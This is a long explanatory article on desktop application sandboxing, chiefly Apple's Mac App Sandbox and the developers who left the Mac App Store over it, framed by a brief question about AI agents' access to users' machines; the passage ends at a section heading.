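# Why Desktop Application Sandboxing Met Resistance, and Whether AI Agents Will Repeat It

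## What a sandbox does to a desktop program

A desktop application sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on a running program's access to files, devices and the network. For most of the history of personal computers, programs ran without one, with all the rights of the person who started them, and programmers wrote their software on that assumption. From 2007 on, Apple, Microsoft and the projects behind the Linux desktop each tried to change this and met resistance. Some developers pulled their products from the official stores, the platforms made exceptions, and many sandboxed programs requested so much access that the sandbox restricted them very little. In 2025 and 2026, the makers of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as editing files or running commands, faced a similar choice about how much of a user's machine their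 products should be able to reach.

### User authority

Operating systems have long kept the users of a shared machine apart. The system records an owner for each file, and when a program tries to open one, the system checks which user started the program but not which program it is. Every program a user starts can therefore open any file that user can, including letters, tax returns and stored mail. A conventional desktop program runs with full *user authority*, meaning it can do everything the logged-in user may do.

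Ivan Krstić (2011), an Apple security engineer, called this the "unfortunate assumption" of desktop security in *Introducing App Sandbox*, a talk to Mac developers, and traced it to Unix in 1971. It did little harm then because the Web was twenty years away, and running a stranger's code meant carrying it to the computer on punched cards or tape. By 2011 a large share of computers had only ever had one user, so separating users from one another protected little, and that one user downloaded programs from dozens of vendors.

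The danger exists even if those vendors are honest. An attacker finds an error in how a program handles data and sends the user a file or message that triggers it. The attacker's instructions then run with all the program's rights. Krstić's example was an imaginary application called Watch Grass Grow, which shows grass growing. Once exploited, it can read all of the user's email and send it abroad, because the system does not limit its rights to those it needs. Careful programming by its author would not be enough to prevent this, because the application also relies on libraries and system frameworks. Its own code may be a small part of what runs, and an attacker needs only one memory error anywhere in that code or the code it links to.

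### Least privilege and how a sandbox enforces it

Sandboxing applies the principle of *least privilege*, one of eight design principles for protection listed in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, is to start from no access and list what to allow. A mistake in such a list leads to a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should be blocked, and normal use may never reveal it.

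A sandbox applies both principles to one program at a time. According to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), a technical overview for developers, it places hard limits on the operations a process (a running program) can perform, and in practice most policies block most operations by default. When the program tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the request against the program's policy. It then either carries out the request or returns an error, "operation not permitted", which the program's own code has to handle. On macOS, a process cannot remove its sandbox once it is applied. *Confinement* means running inside a sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word more narrowly, for an arrangement in which a borrowed program can use data but cannot release it. Desktop sandboxes seldom go that far.

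Writing a tight policy is difficult because a typical process contains a lot of code that its developer did not write. The developer may not know which files and services the system's own libraries use. Most policies therefore change over the years, as the application changes or people learn what the libraries do.

### An exploited program and a malicious one

A sandbox guards much better against a legitimate program that an attacker has exploited than against a program written to do harm. Krstić described Apple's sandbox as a last line of defence and told his audience that it was "not an antivirus system".

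His worked example was Adium, a Mac chat client, which he allowed to read the address book, use the network and open files that the user picks. An attacker who takes over the sandboxed Adium can reach files the user has sent or received since starting it, but almost none of the user's other documents. Reaching those takes a second flaw, usually in the kernel. The attacker can still read the address book and send it over the network, because Adium has permission to do both. The sandbox protects more when the developer requests fewer permissions. It also limits the damage from ordinary bugs, such as a routine that deletes the wrong folder.

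The attacker who writes a malicious program also writes its list of permissions, so he can request whatever the theft requires and build a feature that makes the request look natural. The sandbox still stops the program from reading files that nobody gave it, which a conventional system does not do, but any further protection depends on an app store reviewer or the user refusing the request. Even *User-Driven Access Control*, a 2012 study by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft that assumes the application is hostile, sets two problems aside: users who mistake a fake application for the genuine one, and applications that receive data properly and then leak it.

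### Permissions declared in advance, and access granted by an act

Every sandbox needs a way to give a program enough outside access to be useful. One way is a declaration, a list of permissions that the developer ships with the program. On macOS these permissions are called *entitlements*, and the developer signs them into the program itself. Krstić (2011), in *App Sandbox and the Mac App Store*, told developers to start with the bare minimum, run the program, read the system log for refused operations, and add a permission only when a user-visible feature depends on it. With Adium, he had forgotten to allow outgoing connections. The program started but showed no contact list, the log recorded the refused connection, and checking one more box fixed the problem.

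That was an easy case. To declare a program's permissions, the developer must find out in advance every resource the program uses, and must test every feature again, because calls that have worked for years can start failing. Krstić had seen programs that responded to any failure by retrying the operation 4,096 times while the user waited at a stalled window. Declared permissions are also coarse. The 2011 version had one switch for outgoing network connections and one for incoming, so a developer could not limit a program to a particular server.

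Declarations work even worse when the system shows them to users. Roesner and colleagues criticised the permission lists that Android displayed when a user installed an application, because users had to decide without any context and the grant was permanent. Studies had also found that many applications requested more than they needed and that users paid the lists little attention. The researchers would have kept declarations for the system to read, as an upper limit on a program's access that still holds after an attacker takes the program over.

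The alternative is to grant access while the program runs. The crude form is an approval prompt, which asks the user before the program does something. The prompt looks pointless when the user intended the action, and Roesner and colleagues noted that this teaches people to ignore prompts. Krstić compared the prompt to a car that asks the driver, just before a collision, whether he would like the airbag.

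A *powerbox* avoids the question by reading the answer from something the user does anyway. It is a file dialog that the system runs outside the program. On the Mac it works like this:

1. The confined program requests an ordinary "Open" dialog.
2. The system draws the dialog in a separate process, which does have access to the user's files. On screen it looks like part of the program.
3. The user picks a file.
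4. The system extends the program's sandbox to that file and to no other.

Krstić reasoned that choosing a file in a dialog is about as clear a sign of intent as a user can give a computer. The Linux desktop has an equivalent, the *portal*, which also covers resources such as cameras and screenshots. Roesner and colleagues proposed extending the idea to nearly everything a user owns. Applications would embed buttons that the system controls, so clicking the camera button would itself grant permission to take a picture. In their two user studies, with 139 and 186 people, this approach matched users' expectations better than the systems then on sale.

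A powerbox creates extra work for developers because programs constantly use files the user never chose. Many programs save a document by writing the new version to a second file beside the old one and then swapping the two, so that a crash halfway through destroys nothing. In a sandbox, code that does this by hand fails because the user chose only the document. Apple supplies a routine that returns a permitted place for the temporary copy, but the developer has to know about it and rewrite the code. Some activities have no substitute. Apple's list of restrictions in *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* includes quitting other applications, changing their preferences, and using the accessibility interfaces that assistive software relies on. A product built around one of these cannot enter the sandbox in its current form.

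### A code editor, step by step

Suppose a developer has a code editor that was written to run with all of the user's permissions. It opens a project folder, reopens it after a restart, runs a compiler, loads third-party plugins and uploads the finished files to a server. The developer moves the editor into the macOS sandbox without requesting any special exceptions.

Opening the folder works almost unchanged. The editor declares that it handles files the user selects and shows the system's dialog. When the user picks a folder, the editor gets access to everything nested inside it, according to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*. The editor can't reach files outside the project, such as a library in a neighbouring folder or the settings another tool keeps in the home folder, until the user picks those as well. If the editor looks up the home folder's location, the system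 returns the editor's private folder instead.

Reopening the project the next morning requires a new programming interface. The permission granted through the dialog ends when the editor quits, so the system refuses access if the editor has stored only the project's path, as a conventional editor would. The developer has to create a *security-scoped bookmark*, a stored token that holds both the location and the permission. At the next launch, the editor turns the bookmark back into a location, replaces the bookmark if it has gone stale, and tells the system when access begins and ends. Apple provides another kind of bookmark for project files that refer to material elsewhere, and its example is a programming environment much like this one. All this is a limited amount of work, and users need not notice it.

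The design breaks when the editor runs a compiler. A program that the editor launches directly inherits the editor's sandbox, and Krstić was explicit that there is no way to opt out. A compiler already on the machine then runs under limits it wasn't designed for. Edmund Furse (2020) reported in the mailing-list thread *Compiling and Linking in Sandboxed app using LLVM binary* that his sandboxed application could not use the system's copy of the compiler clang. With a copy packed inside the application, compiling worked, but linking, the step that joins the compiled pieces into a program, failed with the message "cannot be used within an App Sandbox". Denis Antrushin (2020) replied that the linker was probably trying to reach files outside the sandbox, in Apple's development package, Xcode. Chris reported the same message from a different Xcode tool in *Run IBTool from within Sandboxed App*,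 on Apple's developer forum.

Apple's *Embedding a command-line tool in a sandboxed app* describes the approved route, which is to pack the tool inside the editor. The developer signs the tool with exactly two entitlements, one that turns the sandbox on and one that makes the tool inherit the editor's sandbox. Adding others may make it crash on launch. Even if an embedded compiler runs correctly, the editor needs an extra entitlement to write a program into a folder the user selected, and access to that folder does not include the right to run programs there. A built-in terminal has similar trouble because commands typed into it run under the editor's limits. Panic, the company behind the editor Coda, concluded that with sandboxing Coda would have lost its terminal and access to local MySQL databases, among other features.

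Only some plugins work. A plugin is usually code that the editor loads into its own process, and Krstić pointed out that no mainstream system could give different parts of one process different rights. Every plugin therefore has the same permissions as the editor. A plugin that recolours text still works if it is in a folder the editor can read, but one that launches an outside formatting tool or sends commands to another application fails. A hostile plugin can read the open project and, if the editor has network access, send it away. Apple lets developers split components they write themselves into separate processes with separate entitlements. In Krstić's sample, a small downloader, one part had network access but no access to the user's files, and the part that compressed the download had neither. This does not help much with plugins by strangers, because the developer cannot know what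 those plugins will need when signing the editor. The developer can either request broad permissions for every future plugin or accept that some will break.

To upload files, the editor only has to declare outgoing network access, and its transfer code does not change. But if it needs a login key from the home folder, the user has to select the key in the file dialog. The network permission is also not limited to particular servers, so an attacker who took control of the editor could send the project anywhere.

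The editor can get around many of these restrictions by asking the user to select the whole home folder once and keeping a bookmark to it. The user can also switch on full disk access in the system settings, which no program can turn on for itself. These are *broad permissions*, which cover a whole class of resources. MacRumors (2019) reported that BBEdit, a long-established Mac text editor, added a prompt for wider file access when it adopted the sandbox. Such permissions restore most file features. The editor still cannot control other applications or run the user's own tools freely, but an attacker who exploits it can again reach the user's documents, which are what a thief would want.

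### Why phones had it easier

The iPhone used the same kernel mechanism as the Mac, and by June 2011, on Krstić's figures, users had downloaded 14 billion applications that ran under it. Krstić's explanation was that iOS had a sandbox "from day one". Applications could not interfere with one another or the system, and every outside developer wrote for those rules from the start. Android also confines all applications in the kernel. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* documentation, this includes native code, so a developer cannot avoid the sandbox by choosing another language. Neither platform had older phone programs that the rules would break.

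Phone applications also had less need to access anything outside their sandboxes. Whoever writes a sandbox policy must know beforehand what the program will need, which is simple when each application keeps its data in its own folder. Mac users can open a document from anywhere in the file system in whichever application they like, so the files a program will need can be anywhere. Krstić told the developers that Apple could not carry the iOS model over to the Mac wholesale.

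Isolation also inconvenienced users on phones and on the web. Roesner and colleagues gave the example of a user who has to download a photograph from one website and upload it to another because the two sites cannot share it. But people who never had a feature do not miss it the way customers miss one they paid for and then lost in an update, as customers of the confined code editor would have. Apple requires the sandbox for every third-party application on iOS, but on the Mac it requires it only for programs in its own store. A developer who found the sandbox too restrictive could therefore sell the same editor from a website, with user authority intact.

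## How Apple's sandbox worked and became compulsory in its store, 2007–2012

Apple first shipped its sandbox in 2007 as an optional feature of Mac OS X 10.5 (Leopard), almost five years before making it a condition of selling in the Mac App Store. Its original codename was Seatbelt, according to *The Apple Sandbox*, a conference talk by an outside security researcher.

A Seatbelt policy is a short program, written in a dialect of Scheme, that lists what a process may do, such as read one folder. Apple never officially documented the dialect. In *State of the Sandbox*, a University of Hamburg study of Mac applications, Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019) wrote that the early version was easy to bypass and that almost nobody but Apple used it, for system processes. Krstić said in 2011 that Apple had kept the interfaces almost entirely private and used them on the iPhone and for background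 services on the Mac.

Mac OS X 10.7 (Lion), released in 2011, added the App Sandbox, which kept the same enforcement in the kernel. Developers no longer had to write a policy, because Apple supplied one for all graphical programs. Each developer adjusted it by choosing from a short list of entitlements.

### From the developer's list to the kernel's refusal

Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox*, a reference for developers, describes a two-step process. Switching the sandbox on removes most of a program's ability to interact with the system, and each entitlement the developer then adds restores one ability. After the first step alone, the program can run and use its own private folder, but it can't reach the network, print, use the camera or even show an "Open" dialog.

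Lion had fewer than 15 entitlements, covering resources such as files the user selects, the address book, the calendar, the pictures folder and USB devices. Krstić contrasted this with the hundreds of permissions on Android, and said each entitlement should be simple enough for an ordinary user to understand, although the Mac would never display them. The number grew to about 20 a year later and roughly 50 by the time of the Hamburg study. Developers submitting a program to the store also had to tell Apple why it needed each of its entitlements.

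When a developer builds a program, Apple's development software writes the entitlements into the code signature, a cryptographic seal that identifies the program and reveals any later change. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026), an explainer for Mac users, the only way to remove an entitlement is to strip the whole signature and sign the program again, after which it almost certainly won't run. This stops an attacker from quietly adding permissions to a program on disk. It also prevents users from switching off a sandbox they find too tight, even on their own machine.

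The sandbox itself takes effect each time the program starts. Blochberger and colleagues traced the steps:

1. The program starts without a sandbox.
2. The dynamic linker, the system code that loads a program's libraries, looks for the sandbox entitlement.
3. If it finds one, a system library reads the other entitlements and compiles them into a profile, which it stores for later launches.
4. The linker hands the profile to the kernel, and only then passes control to the developer's code.

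The weak point is that the linker runs inside the process it is about to confine. If the set-up fails, or if any of the program's code runs before it finishes, the program has no sandbox. In 2012 a researcher named Swami demonstrated an attack that loaded a library early and replaced a function the set-up needed. Later versions of macOS block this attack. The iPhone doesn't have the same weakness because its kernel terminates any application that lacks a container.

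Each sandboxed program gets a private folder, called a *container*, inside the user's Library folder. It holds the program's preferences, caches and databases. The system ties it to the program's code signature, so another program with the same name cannot claim it. To direct the program there, the system sets two environment variables (named values that a program can read) to point to the container at launch. Apple's own functions then return the container when the program looks up the home folder.

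A program that ignores those functions is not redirected. If a developer hard-codes the path of the real home folder, the kernel refuses access. The same happens with `/tmp`, the traditional place for temporary files on Unix systems. Searches through Spotlight, the Mac's search service, return only results from the container, because even the names of a user's other documents would be a leak. For programs that already had customers, Apple provided a migration file in which the developer lists the old locations of settings and caches. The system moves those files into the container the first time the sandboxed version runs.

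The kernel then checks requests for as long as the program runs. According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, the kernel has around 300 points at which it can consult a security module before carrying out an operation. The sandbox module first applies a policy that covers every process on the machine, then the policy of the requesting process. If either forbids the operation, the kernel refuses it.

### How the powerbox and bookmarks grant files

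The powerbox, in which a system process shows the file dialog and the user's choice grants access, protects files only if the user, not the program, makes that choice. Krstić (2012), in *The OS X App Sandbox*, told developers that a sandboxed program therefore cannot fake mouse movements or keystrokes. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over the program could open the dialog, select the user's tax returns and approve the request.

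A program also needs an entitlement to show the dialog, either read-only or read-write. Without one it cannot ask the user for files at all, so an attacker who exploits it can't use the dialog to trick the user into choosing something valuable. Dragging a file onto the program or picking one from its list of recent items also counts as choosing it. The system leaves the chosen file where it is instead of copying it into the container.

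Krstić defended ending a program's access to files its user had opened when the program quits, since otherwise it would accumulate access to every file the user had ever opened. But the first version of the App Sandbox gave programs no general way to keep that access. According to *Sandbox Deadline* (2012), a post on a Mac developer's blog, a program that used to return to a folder without asking now had to ask for it again every time it started.

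Apple's answer was the security-scoped bookmark, the stored token that let the code editor reopen its project. It arrived in version 10.7.3, early in 2012, and there are two types:

- An *app-scoped* bookmark works only for the program and the user that created it, so a second program that steals it gains nothing. Apple's Mail used one to remember which folder the user had picked for downloads.
- A *document-scoped* bookmark belongs to a document. If a presentation refers to a large film stored elsewhere on the disk, any program that opens the presentation and supports these bookmarks can also open the film. This type covers single files only, and excludes hidden folders and some system locations.

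A sandboxed program must notify the system when it starts and stops using a bookmarked file. If it repeatedly reports starting but never stopping, the kernel eventually blocks it from opening any more user files, including ones the user picks in a dialog or drags in. A developer who forgot the second call could ship a program that worked in a short test but failed after a long day of use.

The sandbox blocked apps from opening related files when the user had chosen only one of them. A film player, for example, couldn't open the subtitle file stored next to a film. OS X 10.8 (Mountain Lion), released in July 2012, let developers declare such pairs in advance, so that choosing the film also gave the player access to its subtitles.

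### Temporary exceptions

Some programs needed things that no ordinary entitlement covered, so Apple created *temporary exception entitlements*, each of which allows something specific that the sandbox would otherwise block. Krstić presented them in 2011 as a way for developers to adopt the sandbox in stages, without redesigning the whole program first.

The exceptions listed in Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements* include ones that let a program open named files or folders the user hasn't chosen, access other programs' preferences, and communicate with named system services. A file exception can cover a folder anywhere on the disk, for reading only or for both reading and writing. The documented format doesn't limit how much the folder may contain, so any limit had to come from Apple's reviewers. Apple's *FAQs on App Sandboxing* (2012) told developers to justify each request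 concisely and said Apple would consider requests case by case.

For many Mac utilities, the most important exception concerned *Apple events*, the messages one Mac program uses to control another. A sandboxed program could receive them but could not send them without an exception. Krstić explained that this was because a program that can control the Finder can reach any file, one that can control Safari can reach any website, and one that can control the Terminal can do anything. An exception therefore had to name each program the developer wanted to control. For example, a remote control for iTunes could get permission to send events only to iTunes.

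The word "temporary" worried people who had to plan products around it. Kent Sutherland, co-founder of the company behind the calendar program Fantastical, was unsure whether the program's features would keep working, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Gaining Renewed Scrutiny as Deadline Approaches* (2012). Krstić acknowledged the alarm that June. He said that Apple events were not going away, and that "temporary" meant Apple did not yet have a safe permanent mechanism for them.

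Mountain Lion added two scripting mechanisms for sandboxed programs. With *access groups*, a program's author marks the commands that sandboxed programs may use. Apple's Mail, for instance, included the command to open a new message with the text filled in, but not the command to send it. If a program has no access groups, developers who want to control it from a sandboxed program still need an exception. The second mechanism is for scripts that users write themselves. A sandboxed program can run these scripts from a special folder with no sandbox limits. It can read that folder but not write to it, so the user has to put the scripts there.

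Temporary exceptions lasted beyond the transition they were meant for. Apple's *Document Revision History* (2017), the change log of its entitlement reference, shows that the company added two more to the documentation in March 2017, almost six years after Krstić introduced such exceptions.

### Apple's reasons

In 2011, Krstić argued for the sandbox by pointing to a change in what attackers wanted. By his account, malware that spread by email and stole data barely existed before 2005, and by 2007 the security industry was registering over 5,000 kinds of it. Mac users had mostly escaped it, and Apple wanted to keep it that way. He argued that preventing break-ins would not be enough, because a defender must protect everything all the time while an attacker needs only one mistake. Car makers install airbags even though they also try to prevent crashes, but desktop computers had nothing similar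 to limit the damage when prevention failed.

Developers of small programs often asked him why anyone would bother to attack theirs. He again pointed to the code they had not written, since a program that displays a single web page includes millions of lines of Apple's browser code. This helps explain why Apple would make the sandbox compulsory. By this argument, the developers who needed it were honest people who saw no danger in their own work, and few of them would have adopted it voluntarily.

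Krstić relied on Gatekeeper, a separate Mountain Lion feature that checks where software comes from, to deal with programs written to do harm. Blochberger and colleagues found no official threat model, so they pieced one together from Apple's marketing, documentation and patents, which did not quite agree. The documentation excluded deliberately malicious software, while a patent gave it as a reason for sandboxing. Blochberger's team read the exclusion as an admission that a malicious program can still abuse whatever permissions it has.

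Apple also wanted control of the store, and Krstić was open about it. Apple designed the App Sandbox "especially with the Mac App Store in mind", and it enforced much of what the store's rules already prohibited. Krstić described this as "putting teeth behind restrictions that already exist" and told developers not to expect draconian new ones. But over the following year it became clear that programs Apple had already approved for the store could not run in the sandbox without losing features.

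### Three deadlines

In June 2011 Apple told developers that every program submitted to the Mac App Store from November would have to use the sandbox. Apple first published its reference guide to the entitlements on 28 September, weeks before the rule was to take effect. By 3 November it had postponed the deadline to 1 March 2012, according to *An Apple, Inc. Sandbox to play in* (Porter, 2011), a diary entry for the SANS Internet Storm Center.

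On 21 February, nine days before that deadline, Apple postponed it again, to 1 June. In a statement reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps*, Apple said the extra time would let developers use the new entitlements in version 10.7.3 and new programming interfaces in its development tools. AppleInsider counted this as the third delay in *Apple extends Mac App Store sandboxing restriction deadline to June 1*, because it believed Apple had originally intended to require the sandbox when the store opened in early 2011. Other reports from the time start counting from November.

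The postponement was hard to avoid. Apple had added the new entitlements, which covered security-scoped bookmarks, to its reference guide on 16 February, two weeks before the rule was due to apply. Any program that needed to reopen a folder the next day depended on them. Versions 10.7.0 to 10.7.2 lacked them, so developers could not rely on them for customers who had not updated. One developer told MacRumors that enforcing the March date would probably have caused major problems because of the remaining bugs.

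When Apple set the new date, it also promised in its FAQ that programs already in the store would stay there without the sandbox and could still receive bug fixes after 1 June. The rule would apply to new programs. Apple repeated the promise in an email to developers, reprinted in MacStories' *Apple Confirms Sandboxing Deadline For Mac App Store Apps on June 1* (2012), and invited anyone with technical obstacles to get in touch.

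Existing programs would not be removed immediately, but developers could release only bug fixes for them without sandboxing. A developer who wanted to add a feature would have to sandbox the whole program, and perhaps remove other features to do it. Daniel Jalkut of Red Sweater, a Mac software company, welcomed the concession but expected many programs to slowly die in the store because the entitlements they needed did not exist. Tao Effect, however, withdrew its program Espionage 3, telling customers that the June deadline applied to it even though Espionage had already been in the store.

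Several developers had asked Apple to delay the deadline by a few weeks, until after its annual conference, where its engineers could explain the rules. Apple kept the 1 June deadline, and the conference opened on 11 June. Krstić began his talk there by asking who had brought a pitchfork, and remarked that many people had. By then, some well-known programs had adopted the sandbox without much trouble, including the image editor Pixelmator and the password manager 1Password, which had done so in September 2011.

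### Why developers felt bound to the store

Apple confirmed in the FAQ that the requirement did not apply to programs sold outside the store. In 2012, however, a developer who left the store also lost access to iCloud, Apple's service for syncing a user's data across their devices.

iClarified's *Mac App Store Sandbox Leaves Developers Frustrated* (2012) quoted the technology columnist Andy Ihnatko on how the conditions fitted together. Apple was shutting down MobileMe, its older synchronisation service, so programs that relied on it had to move to iCloud. Apple allowed a program to use iCloud only if the developer sold it in the store, and it accepted new programs into the store only with a sandbox. A developer whose customers already synchronised their data between two Macs could adopt the sandbox, build a replacement for iCloud or take the feature away.

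Apple's security argument does not explain the first of these conditions. A sandboxed program sold from a developer's website would have protected its users just as well, but it could not use iCloud. The condition made developers more likely to sell through the store, where sandboxing was compulsory.

Leaving the store had other drawbacks. People who had bought a program there had to switch to a separate version to keep receiving updates, and Ihnatko noted that store sellers had no simple way to contact their customers. Mountain Lion would also let users restrict a Mac to software from the store.

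Developers also complained that Apple sold its own programs in the store without a sandbox. Apple had sandboxed some of the programs that came with the Mac (Preview in Lion and Mail in Mountain Lion). But it could also change the system to suit its own software, while other companies could only request an exception.

### Which programs could not comply

Whether a program could enter the sandbox depended less on how risky it was than on whether Apple had written an entitlement for what it did. The main gaps on 1 June 2012 were these:

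| Kind of program | What the sandbox blocked | What a developer could request |
|---|---|---|
| Text expanders and keyboard-macro tools, such as TextExpander and Keyboard Maestro | Typing into other programs and operating them | Nothing |
| Controllers for iTunes or other programs, such as CoverSutra | Sending Apple events | A temporary exception for each program to be controlled |
| Tools that work across the whole disk | Files the user had not picked | A temporary exception for listed folders |
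| Tools that change other programs' settings | Other programs' preferences | No dedicated entitlement; Apple documented a temporary exception in September 2012 |
| Tools that need administrator rights or add code to the kernel | Both of these | Nothing |
| Programs that work together with a separate helper | Sharing files and messages with the helper | Temporary exceptions; Apple documented a permanent entitlement in July 2012 |

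For some of these programs the obstacle was mostly timing. Developers with helper programs needed an entitlement that Apple documented seven weeks after the deadline. In the meantime, some found ways around the sandbox. Munz, president of Unmarked Software, told reporters in February 2012 that he was writing a separate helper that store customers could download elsewhere to restore the missing features. He admitted that it "sort of defeats the purpose". The program in the store would satisfy Apple's rule, while an unsandboxed helper on the same Mac did what the sandbox prohibited.

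More time would not solve the problem that text expanders had with the sandbox. A text expander watches what the user types in every program and replaces abbreviations with full phrases. On a Mac, it does this through the accessibility interfaces that assistive software uses. A program with full access to those interfaces could also press the buttons in the powerbox's dialog and so gain access to any file. An entitlement for full accessibility access would therefore have let a program bypass the rest of the sandbox.

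A narrower permission might still have been possible. Craig Hockenberry, a Mac developer, agreed that one program should not be able to control another, but in a request quoted in *Add Security Access Groups for Accessibility APIs* (2014), he asked Apple for limited forms of access, similar to the groups it had already created for Apple events. Apple's documentation still rules out accessibility control in the sandbox. In *Unable to submit my macOS window‑manager app*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple support engineer told the maker of a window-arranging tool that no such entitlement existed and that, as far as he could tell, the developer's only option was to distribute the program outside the store.

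## Mac developers who left, returned or sandboxed by choice, 2012–2024

From early 2012, the sandbox led some Mac developers to go back to selling outside the Mac App Store, as they had before it existed. *Posts Tagged "Sandboxing"*, an index on the blog of the Mac developer Michael Tsai, contains thirteen headlines announcing a departure from the store, from TextExpander 4 in June 2012 to PopClip in March 2024. The true number is higher, because Tsai had not tagged most of his posts from before September 2012. The headlines do not include the reasons for leaving. Some developers blamed the sandbox alone, while others listed it among several complaints about the store. Other programs never entered the store. According to Koch (2012), in *TeXpad (LaTeX iPad editor app) dev's blog post*, the sandbox was the reason that TeXShop, an editor for the typesetting system TeX, had never been submitted.

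### Programs that would have lost features

Atlassian (2012) announced in February that it would stop sending updates of SourceTree to the store once the rule took effect, then set for 1 March. SourceTree is a graphical front end for Git and Mercurial, which programmers use to track versions of their code. It used the login keys and settings that a programmer had already set up in the home folder for the command-line versions of those tools. A sandboxed SourceTree would look for them in its container and find none. Apple's migration file could move files into the container but not copy them. When SourceTree's developer tried it on his own login settings, the program could connect to servers, but the originals were gone from the home folder.

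SourceTree also suggested a destination folder, based on earlier choices, when a user pasted in the address of a code repository. Inside the sandbox, the user would have to pick each destination by hand in the file dialog. Atlassian also expected SourceTree to lose access to around 90 per cent of a user's saved repositories at every restart. Just after Atlassian's post appeared, Apple published the documentation for security-scoped bookmarks, which address this problem. Atlassian said that this did not yet change its decision.

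Temporary exceptions could have restored some features, such as opening the Terminal at a project's folder. But Apple had said it would eventually withdraw them, and SourceTree's developer would have to justify them at every review. He had already appealed several times after reviewers rejected behaviour that earlier reviewers had approved, and he had won each time. He also worried that rival programs outside the store would still find users' settings automatically. If customers asked why SourceTree could not, his only good answer would be that Apple had forced the change.

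SourceTree is the clearest case of an app leaving the Mac App Store because of the sandbox. Atlassian offered the new versions free on its own site and, in its long explanation, never mentioned Apple's commission or the price of upgrades. It called sandboxing "a good idea" but objected that Apple had built it for programs that do little more than open one document at a time.

TextExpander had even less choice, because it has to watch what the user types in every program. Its maker, Smile, released version 4 on 21 June 2012 and kept it out of the store, as The Loop's *TextExpander 4 adds features, leaves Mac App Store* (2012) reported that day. TextExpander also let users write their own scripts to control other programs, but Apple's exceptions had to name each program in advance. *The App Store, sandboxing, and AppleScript* (2011) had pointed out that an accurate list for TextExpander would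 have to include every program on the Mac.

Leaving also let Smile offer upgrade discounts, which the store had no way to do. According to TidBITS (2012), Smile charged new customers $34.95 and existing ones $15, and gave the upgrade free to anyone who had bought the program after 15 January. *Apple's Vision for Paid Upgrades* (2012) describes how Bento, a database program, handled upgrades in the store. The new version replaced the old one there as a separate purchase. Someone who had bought the old version the week before got no discount, and the developer could no longer send bug fixes to people who kept it.

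Panic tried to comply for longer than most developers. In *Coda and Sandboxing* (December 2012), Panic told customers that it had to sandbox its web editor before it could add features to the store version, and listed what would change. For example, users would have to select their project folders again and could no longer jump to a folder by typing its path. Tsai, in a post of the same title, thought this was about the best outcome a developer could hope for.

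Seventeen months later, on 14 May 2014, Panic (2014) announced that Coda 2.5 would not be sandboxed and would therefore leave the store. The team had kept finding new parts of the program that failed, and called Coda "something of a sandboxing worst-case scenario". Apple had not rejected it. Panic thanked Apple's staff for suggesting workarounds and offering temporary exceptions, but said it had run out of time with the rest of the update almost finished. Leaving the store meant losing iCloud, so Panic spent many months building its own synchronisation service. Gruber (2014), a technology columnist, noted that Apple had named Coda one of the store's best programs in 2012 and had given it a design award in 2013 that only store programs could win.

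Some developers adopted the sandbox and then gave up. QuickCursor, a small utility that worked with other Mac programs, behaved differently on different users' machines, and its developer could not find out why. The developer withdrew it on 11 December 2012 and told recent buyers to ask Apple about refunds (Grey, 2012, *QuickCursor has been removed from sale due to ongoing sandbox conflicts*).

PopClip stayed in the Mac App Store without a sandbox for almost twelve years. It offers actions on text that the user selects in any program, so sandboxing it "was, and still is, impossible", its developer wrote. It could stay after June 2012 because Apple had promised to leave existing programs alone. By 2024 the developer could no longer add features to the store version, and PopClip left the store.

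### Departures with several causes

Postbox, an email program, left the Mac App Store in July 2012, and its founder, Sherman Dickman, gave commercial reasons. Tsai's *Postbox and the Mac App Store* (2012) quotes him as saying that his company already had its own online shop and purchase policies, and that the Mac App Store was not developing fast enough to support version 3 on the same terms. Pixel Envy's *Postbox and the Mac App Store* explains that those terms were chiefly free trials and discounted upgrades. Neither passage mentions the sandbox.

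The claim that the sandbox drove Postbox out comes from Marco Arment, the developer of the reading app Instapaper. In *The Mac App Store’s future of irrelevance*, he wrote that "if you read between the lines a bit", Postbox had put up with the lack of paid upgrades until the sandbox became "the last straw". He said he had often seen this pattern since 1 June, but gave no evidence specific to Postbox. Engadget's *Marco Arment on the Mac App Store's future* then reported, without the hedge, that Postbox left partly because of Apple's sandboxing requirements. Arment may have been right, since the timing fits and companies do not always publish all their reasons. But by Dickman's own account, Postbox would have had reason to leave even without the sandbox.

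Sketch, a design program, announced on 1 December 2015 that it was leaving the Mac App Store (MacRumors, *Popular Design App 'Sketch' Leaves Mac App Store*, 2015). Sketch's *Leaving the Mac App Store* gives three reasons: review took at least a week, upgrade pricing was still unavailable, and the sandbox and other technical rules prevented some features the company wanted to add. The company said that many of these problems would not have worried it much on their own, but together they made staying hard to justify. The previous month, an expired certificate had affected many programs that customers had bought in the store. Sketch said this had not prompted the decision but made the company feel vindicated. Sketch had a weaker reason to leave over the sandbox than Panic did, because it complained only about features it wanted to add, while Panic would have had to remove features that Coda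 customers already used.

The order of events does not always show why a developer stayed out of the Mac App Store. Panic kept Transmit 5, its file-transfer program, out of the store when it released the program in July 2017. The Mac Observer's *Panic Releases Transmit 5 File Transfer Utility for Mac* reported the company's reason at the time, which was that Apple offered no way to provide a demo. Pixel Envy's *Transmit 5, the Mac App Store, and Privileged File Operations* quotes a different account from 2018, in which Panic said it had doubted that Transmit would work well enough in the sandbox and that Apple cared much about the Mac store. Both accounts could be true, but an outsider who had only the first would have classified Transmit as a case about pricing.

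The text editor BBEdit left in October 2014, according to Tsai's index. The sandbox probably restricted it more than it did Sketch, because a general text editor needs files from all over the disk, but the index lists only the date, not the reason.

### Arment's case that the rule hurt buyers

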